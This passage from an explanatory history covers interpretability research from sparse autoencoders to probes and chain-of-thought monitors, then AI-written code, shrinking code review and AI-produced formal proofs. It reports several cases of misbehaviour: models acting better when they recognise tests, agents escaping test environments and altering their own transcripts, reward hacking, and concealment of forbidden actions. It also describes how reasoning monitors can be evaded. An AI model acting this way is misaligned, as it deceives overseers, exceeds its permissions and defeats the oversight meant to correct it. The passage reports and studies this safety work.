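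*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at once on average. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team fixed this feature at ten times the highest value it normally reached, the model described itself as the bridge.

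Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model reported an error in correct code. When they turned it down, the model ignored a real error and gave the result the code would have produced without the error. Turning up a feature for addition made the model answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2. In these cases the researchers could predict what an edit would do.

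The team also found features related to lying, seeking power and writing insecure code. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies. An auditor would have to find out when such a feature is active and what it does.

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its study of GPT-4 two weeks later. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sparsity penalty, which had made features look weaker than they were, with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. The team also reduced the share of "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of ten million words and word fragments. Only 7% of the 16 million features in OpenAI's autoencoder were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest, where about 12 million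 remained in use.

All of these features could have had good names and still have missed most of what the model did. The teams reported how closely their autoencoders matched the original activity, but used different measures:

| Study | Model | Features | Match with the original activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one layer, 512 neurons | 4,096 | kept 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction |
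| Bricken and colleagues | the same | 131,072 | kept 94.5% of that benefit |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1, 4 and 34 million | explained at least 65% of the variation in activity |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power |

The last result looks much worse than the others, mainly because the measure is stricter. Bricken and colleagues compared the damage from using the rebuilt activity with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero. By a measure of this kind, the GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2%. But a large model predicts very badly with a layer's activity set to zero, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, and 12 with the activity at zero. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.18 has recovered 98.2% of the difference, yet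 developers may have needed a great deal of computing power to get the loss from 2.18 down to 2. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, with their autoencoder substituted, predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Researchers also warned that names for features can be too broad. One feature became active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an earlier automatic check would still give a high score to the explanation that it responds to every "stop". OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) acknowledged that many features showed no clear pattern, and that a full account of a leading model might take billions or trillions of them. The features also came from a single point in the network. In Olah's comparison with ordinary software, OpenAI's team had a partial list of a program's variables, without the instructions that use them.

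### Conviction, fear and recruitment

By the time OpenAI published these results, it had broken up the Superalignment team that produced them, less than a year into the team's planned four years. Simon Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of the study's nine authors, Sutskever and Leike, had left within the past month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

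Other people carried the work between companies. Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote both OpenAI's 2022 plan and the GPT-4 study, had moved to Anthropic by January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) listed him there. Neel Nanda, the second author of Anthropic's 2021 paper, went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind. Charities helped direct the field as well as fund it. The safety group Apollo Research compiled *Open Problems* for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, and used it to recommend what researchers should work on next.

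The research lapsed at OpenAI after Olah left and grew at Anthropic, which he helped to found, although both companies faced the same scientific problem. This is good evidence that the founders' convictions mattered. Anthropic also cited its staff's earlier success with image networks as a reason to think the research could succeed. But conviction does not explain why OpenAI resumed the research in 2023 without Olah.

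Fear of deceptive models may explain that better. Anthropic stated this reason outright, and OpenAI's planned search for problematic internals fits it. The fear can't have started the research, since Olah's team began work on circuits the year before Hubinger and his co-authors published their argument. It doesn't necessarily lead to interpretability either. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers already worried that models might learn to tell people what they wanted to hear, but chose to train other models to help people catch this behaviour.

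The companies also wanted to hire. In announcing Superalignment, OpenAI told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" Anthropic evidently recruited well, since only four of its 2024 study's 26 authors had worked on its first paper about language models. Cunningham was one of the newcomers. The research could also bring the companies public credit. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the promise of computing power "a real and meaningful commitment", though he doubted that the plan would work. Still, companies interested only in their reputations would have had little reason to publish how many features were dead or how much of GPT-4's ability the autoencoder lost.

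A commercial motive is harder to rule out. Understanding a model might help developers make it more capable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* treats this as a risk of the research, while Sharkey and colleagues treat it partly as a goal because they hope that understanding models will improve training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave making models more capable as a reason for its investment. But Anthropic has said that it generally does not publish research on that subject, so its publications would be unlikely to contain evidence of such a motive.

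## Why laboratories moved from full explanation to monitoring, 2025 and 2026

After Anthropic and OpenAI split their models' activity into millions of features, researchers tried using features like these for practical tasks and often found that simpler methods worked better. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of how models work, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Both teams now put more effort into catching and investigating models that misbehave.

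### A simpler method does better

Researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuilt a model's activity from a few features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well they did at a practical task, recognizing users who want help with something harmful. Such users often add a "jailbreak", text meant to get past a model's safety training, for instance by asking the model to play a character in a television show.

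The team used Gemma 2, a DeepMind model with nine billion weights. The researchers collected 4,046 requests for training and made many of them harder to classify by adding jailbreaks to harmful requests and turning other harmful texts into innocent questions, such as how many words the text contains. The main test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that the team had kept out of training.

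The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in one layer of the model by a learned weight and adds up the results. The three-sign junk filter works the same way, but the probe has thousands of inputs, and none of them has a name. The probe's AUC, the measure Caruana's team used for the pneumonia models, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

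Smith and colleagues had expected the features to do better on new requests. A probe with thousands of inputs can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the differences that matter. The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. It scored about 0.002 lower than the first probe on familiar requests and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones, so the autoencoder was losing some of the information the first probe had used.

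An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well and still miss something important. Suppose the topic of a request shifts the activity by 10 units, and harmful intent shifts it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. An autoencoder that captures only the topic still accounts for 100 of the 101 units of squared distance, or 99%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had explained at least 65% of the variation in that model's activity.

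The features did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One feature separated harmful from harmless requests very well, but it was responding to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences, which probably helped the probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect similar faults. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they described being "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong method to compare with.

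Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They said their own result alone would not have changed their priorities, but other teams had reported similar failures at removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. They still saw some use for the method. An Anthropic team had found it slightly better for detecting misuse of biology, and harmful intent may be too vague an idea to correspond to a few features. A probe also cannot replace an explanation, since it can detect harmful intent without showing what the model does with that information.

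### An "MRI for AI"

A month later, Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, asked other companies to put more resources into interpretability research. He wanted something like a medical MRI scan that would reveal, before a model's release, whether it tended to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. He thought testers could not settle this from behavior alone, because a deceptive model could deceive them too, and he compared the attempt to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

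Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei expected the full scan to take five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the scan would probably come too late. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would let American companies use part of their lead to work on understanding their own models.

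Amodei's evidence for optimism was mixed. In one experiment, some Anthropic researchers planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total. He also said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, which gave the company a business reason for the research apart from making its models more capable.

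In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the detailed approach would probably never work. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, had criticized it for years. One version of the article exaggerates DeepMind's decision by stating that the company had lowered the priority of all mechanistic interpretability. The version on AI Frontiers correctly refers only to sparse autoencoders.

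Hendrycks and Hiscott compared language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also argued that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If such a short explanation were complete, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. An incomplete explanation would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

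This is a strong argument against summarizing a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining one behavior at a time, as Google's engineers did when they traced a bad search result to one signal.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. The components did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent", which ignores Anthropic's experiment with the planted flaw. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach that Hendrycks had helped to develop. DeepMind's probe for harmful intent fits this advice.

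### DeepMind changes its aim

By September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead", according to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin. On December 1, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had moved from complete reverse engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability.

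They regretted spending much of 2024 improving their sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores without knowing how low the error had to be or what an autoencoder with a given error was good for. They now wanted every project to have a proxy task, a measurable job chosen because success at it would be evidence of progress toward safe AI. They also wanted researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to invent new ones only if those failed.

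The main example came from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. That figure is a good estimate of how the model would behave outside tests only if the subtraction removed the recognition and changed little else, but it removed the recognition only partly.

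In this case there is good evidence that one laboratory influenced another. Nanda and colleagues called Anthropic's work their motivating example, and in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda listed it among the case studies that had influenced his thinking. The group also gave other reasons for the change, including rapid progress in AI and the field's record. They did not ask others to stop trying to reverse engineer whole models.

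In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes the questions it now prefers, such as whether a model that put a security hole into code for monitoring other models did so deliberately or was merely confused. Engineers need to know because a deliberate attack calls for a much stronger response. The team thought interpretability was good at suggesting explanations but bad at giving complete or precise ones, so it was better suited to investigating one incident than to proving a model safe. This approach gives up, at least for now, Olah's hope of showing that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing.

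Some readers thought the team had given up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that scientists who demand to know this beforehand will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that looking inside a model takes extra work, and that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on some task, they will keep whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Koch and Peterson describe benchmarks having the same effect on machine learning as a whole. But the alternative also has a drawback, since DeepMind's researchers had spent much of a year improving their results on a measure of reconstruction,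 from which they learned little.

### Reading what a model writes

One of the simplest methods on DeepMind's list is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A second model can read this text and alert a person if, for example, the first plans to fake a test result. Norvig had warned that explanations given after a decision may be invented. A chain of thought has an advantage because the model writes it first and then uses it, as people use notes in a long calculation. On hard tasks, a model may be unable to reach the answer without it. Still, nothing forces the model to write down everything that affects its decision.

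In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later said its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the monitor had been running.

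Investigators from two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked into how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a program would use the transcripts for scoring. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. It also could not run the main model again. Henry observes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's describes anyone examining the model's internal activity. He attributes this partly to the state of the tools, since DeepMind's team had said that most of them do not work well on long reasoning or on agents in complex environments.

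Developers can also damage the chain of thought themselves. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a programming task by a forbidden shortcut and an average of 0.6 for an honest attempt. To discourage shortcuts, engineers subtract 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions one. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 1, so training favors taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

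An engineer who read only the reasoning would then see fewer shortcuts and might think the model was improving, even if it was taking as many as before. Google DeepMind's team warned in its companion post that a change to training could accidentally put pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, and so break this kind of monitoring.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that overseers can rely less and less on what the most capable models write. Google DeepMind's team had also expected developers to eventually turn to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because numbers can carry more information. A monitor that reads text could not read this reasoning until somebody found a way to translate the numbers.

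### Reading a model's activity

Probes add little computation because they use numbers the model already calculates, which matters to a company that handles millions of requests. Suppose 100 out of ten million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 99% of these but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so acting on every flag would be a mistake. But a slower model that needs more computation can then check only the roughly 10,100 flagged requests instead of all ten million. DeepMind's team recommended probes as a first layer for this reason.

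Researchers have also used probes to catch models that cheat. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes, as Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot. The company built probes that detect the signal while a model is working.

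A probe can detect only what somebody has trained it to detect. Anthropic researchers have tried to get around this by translating a model's activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model they are studying. The first learns to describe a record of the model's activity in words, and the second learns to rebuild the record from that description. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt record is to the original. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of sparse autoencoders, was one of the project's three lead researchers.

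The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

The training does not directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the first copy writes that the model "suspects a test run by a university". If the second copy can rebuild the activity from "suspects a test" alone, training does little to remove the mention of a university, which the first copy may have made up. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool can invent the thoughts an overseer wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

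Anthropic has a second tool for reading activity, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one set of numbers changes when another set does, so the lens extends the idea behind gradient-based saliency maps. It averages these tables over many positions in texts and uses the result to read out which concepts a middle layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) found that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their improved version sorts the activity into groups, calculates a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

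Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained how far Anthropic's plans had changed. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey gave several reasons:

- Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
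- AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things.
- A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activity into text was working.

Lindsey's first two reasons depend on what models could do in 2026, so DeepMind's announcement a year earlier does not fully explain Anthropic's. DeepMind's post may still have had some influence, since the two teams knew each other's work well. Amodei's timetable would be another reason to prefer quick results, because he had expected very powerful AI to arrive before the full scan was ready.

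Anthropic now uses monitors based on these tools in its products, but Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Anthropic was still short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems with less than a month left before 2027.

### The case that neurons were readable after all

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's coauthors on *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

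*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron should retrieve it by reading that combination, but Cammarata found none that does. He also knows of no other published example of such a circuit. Another famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both.

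The last layer of InceptionV1, the network in *Zoom In*, had seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata blames faults in its design, made worse by weak tools. He trained a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he varied the size of the network by a factor of 300, neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for many kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated things when they run out of room, the small versions should have been the most confusing.

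For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's positive and negative values may mean different things, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

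Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because of how they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. Tools can also make a neuron's responses look unrelated. A neuron for the Titanic was often predicting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool looked only at earlier words, so the neuron seemed to respond to unrelated text as well.

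Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on several judgments. If auditors include passages that activate a neuron only weakly, they will find more jobs. They also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. He nearly left the figure out, and advises readers to treat it as a rough indication. In the samples he examined more closely, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active, but these samples were small.

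His conclusion has some independent support. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's own neurons give as sparse a description of its activity as the features of a sparse autoencoder. They used this finding to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

Other researchers were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are closer than they look, because someone might name the job of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

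inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons such an explanation would have to cover. A companion paper by Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others had kept only the most active neurons for each word or word fragment and set the rest to zero. In one model, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts tested, or 7.8%, were enough to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the largest needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron may be clear, yet a reader has more of them to follow at every step.

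Superposition may also occur outside the neurons, in the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models compress features in this stream, where they most need to save space, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too many errors. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers would still need other tools for the stream. DeepMind's probe for harmful intent, for example, read the stream.

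Lindsey's reasons for working on monitors would still hold if Cammarata were right. Even if researchers can interpret neurons directly, they need time to work out how millions of them interact, and Anthropic wants to catch misbehavior in the models it already has.

### How this differs from relying on tests

LeCun argued in 2017 that people can trust a model without understanding it if it does well in trials. DeepMind's researchers now judge their own tools in a similar way, by measured results. But they use those tools to look inside the model, because trials alone have become less reliable. Unlike aspirin, which acts the same way inside and outside a clinical trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognized a test. Testers who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it never misbehaved.

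The monitors still depend on tests. Smith and colleagues could measure how well their probe worked because people can usually agree on whether a request is harmful. To test a probe that detects deception, researchers need examples in which they know a model is deceiving someone, and they often have to create these by training a model to deceive. A model that learned to deceive on its own might do so differently, so a probe with an excellent test score could still miss that deception.

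Monitoring can also miss problems that nobody thought to look for, which was Caruana's worry. Doctors who looked through the pneumonia graphs found patterns they were not searching for, but a probe has to be trained on a particular problem. Tools that turn activity into text can, like the graphs, reveal something nobody asked about. But the text comes from another neural network and can be made up, whereas the graphs were the model's actual calculation.

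One advantage of monitors over trials and graphs is that they can work while a model is in use. A monitor can raise an alarm about a new version or situation if it detects the problem and someone has switched it on.

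## When learned models write the source code, 2025 and 2026

The models that laboratories were trying to monitor also wrote code. Karpathy had predicted in 2017 that neural networks would replace much of the world's hand-written software, but by 2026 they were producing large amounts of new code in ordinary languages such as Python. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of code changes labeled as AI-written at one software company rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. People can still read, test and edit such code, but often they don't, because the models write it faster than anyone can read it.

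### From replacing code to writing it

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy described a "Software 3.0" in which people program a language model in plain English. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarized the idea as the prompt becoming the source code. He also observed that Software 2.0 had not replaced Software 1.0, and that people still had to check what the models produced.

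A prompt is less specific than a line of code. "Write a junk filter that never flags anyone I know" leaves unclear whether a shop that once sent the user a receipt counts as someone they know. Unlike a compiler, a language model has to fill in such gaps, and it may fill them differently the next time. But its output is a program, so people can read it to find out how the filter treats the shop. When Karpathy called the dataset source code, "compiling" it produced a set of weights instead.

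In a 2026 talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy said that traditional computers automate what people can specify in code, while language models automate what people can verify. By "verify" he meant that a computer can score the result, which is a much weaker standard than proof. Developers train these models partly by reward, which requires an automatic score. Programming suits this training because a computer can run a program, count the tests it passes and repeat this thousands of times. But the score's value depends on the quality of the tests. If they use only 20 sample messages, a program that lists the 20 right answers scores as well as a working filter.

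Neural networks became so good at writing the software they were supposed to replace partly because code can be tested. Programmers had long kept control of code partly by running it and checking the results, and the same checks could now train a model. Other causes were the huge amount of source code on the internet and companies' willingness to pay for help with programming. Ordinary code also remains useful once a model can write it. A one-line rule checks a message almost for free and gives the same answer every time, while sending every message to a large language model costs money.

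Karpathy still expects neural networks to replace some programs. He had built MenuGen, an app that photographed a restaurant menu, extracted the text, generated pictures of the dishes and produced an illustrated menu. He later found that Google's Gemini could produce the illustrated menu directly from the photograph and a one-sentence prompt. "That app shouldn't exist," he concluded, according to Aktagon's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026). If the app showed the wrong dish, a programmer could check whether it had misread the text or generated a bad picture, but the single prompt leaves no separate steps to inspect. In the same talk, Karpathy suggested that neural networks might eventually run the whole computer and use conventional processors as assistants, though he did not know how this would happen.

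For now, Karpathy saw his own understanding as a limit, because he still had to know what was worth building and how to direct the AI agents that built it. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying "I feel like I'm becoming a bottleneck".

### Who reads the code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the shared code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company gave its engineers AI coding tools with no spending limit.

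He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
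| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and their output rose by about 12% when they started, then kept rising as they used the tools more. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Two other statistical methods gave an average increase of 14% to 18%, too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

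The effect on review is clearer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. If the shares in the table start from the same period, 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 went without human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of them went without human review, nine times as many as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

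Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. On the other hand, someone who approves a change without comment may never have read it closely, so the company may have lost less scrutiny than the figures suggest.

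Code review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works. A company that replaces a reviewer with an AI tool that finds just as many bugs can still be left with fewer people who could repair the system. Those who remain may trust the system only because they depend on it, as Rosenberg warned in 1980.

This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, but researchers have found less review in some open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organizations. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, a rate that had not changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removed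 the gap, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the study's term for what are apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects usually take longer to accept changes from such outsiders, but when the outsiders used AI, their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

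### Proof in weeks

Some engineers turned to formal verification to make up for no longer reading the code. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) argues that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of programs, so people need other kinds of assurance. Agents also make it possible to write proofs with much less effort.

The standard example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in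 a project with the start-up Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The project started from fuzz tests that engineers had already written for the libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned each of 239 tests into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

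OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a region of memory. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. De Millo and colleagues were probably right in 1979 that nobody would want to hear about such long proofs, but Rocq can check them without anyone having to read them.

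The comparison with seL4 makes the saving look larger than it is, because the seL4 team proved that its kernel does what a detailed specification requires, while the 239 statements require only that a program not crash. A junk filter that flagged every message would meet that requirement. The statements also assume a particular type of processor, a simplified model of Linux and a program that does one thing at a time. OpenNET also describes a result closer to seL4's, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

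The company Theorem has a better estimate of the time saved, because it covers a single task. In its *lf-lean* project, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook and proved that the translations were faithful. Theorem estimated that people would have needed three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs. The models handled 97% of the statements alone, and people spent about two days on the six hardest. Nobody had to write a specification by hand, because the original text served as one.

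### What somebody still has to check

A proof checker checks a program against a statement about it, and the result does not depend on who wrote either. People can therefore accept a proved program without trusting the model that wrote it. For the same reason, the proof is not evidence that the model is trustworthy. The model may later write a faulty program. When it works as an agent, it may delete a file or break into a network, and its weights determine those actions, not the program it proved correct. Researchers can prove some facts about neural networks directly, but only narrow ones about networks far smaller than a leading language model.

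The proof also covers only what the specification covers. Suppose a model writes a junk filter and proves that it never flags a known sender. The filter could also forward a copy of every message to a stranger, and the proof would still hold. If the model writes the specification as well, it might have trouble with messages that contain links and prove the claim only for messages without them. A user who hears only that the filter is "formally verified" won't know about the exception. Somebody therefore has to read the specification. Reading one sentence is much easier than reading a whole program, but specifications for real systems can be very long.

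The compression program lean-zip shows that bugs can lie outside what a proof covers. Ten AI agents built it and proved it correct in the proof language Lean, according to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*. A test then ran it 105 million times with Claude's help. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

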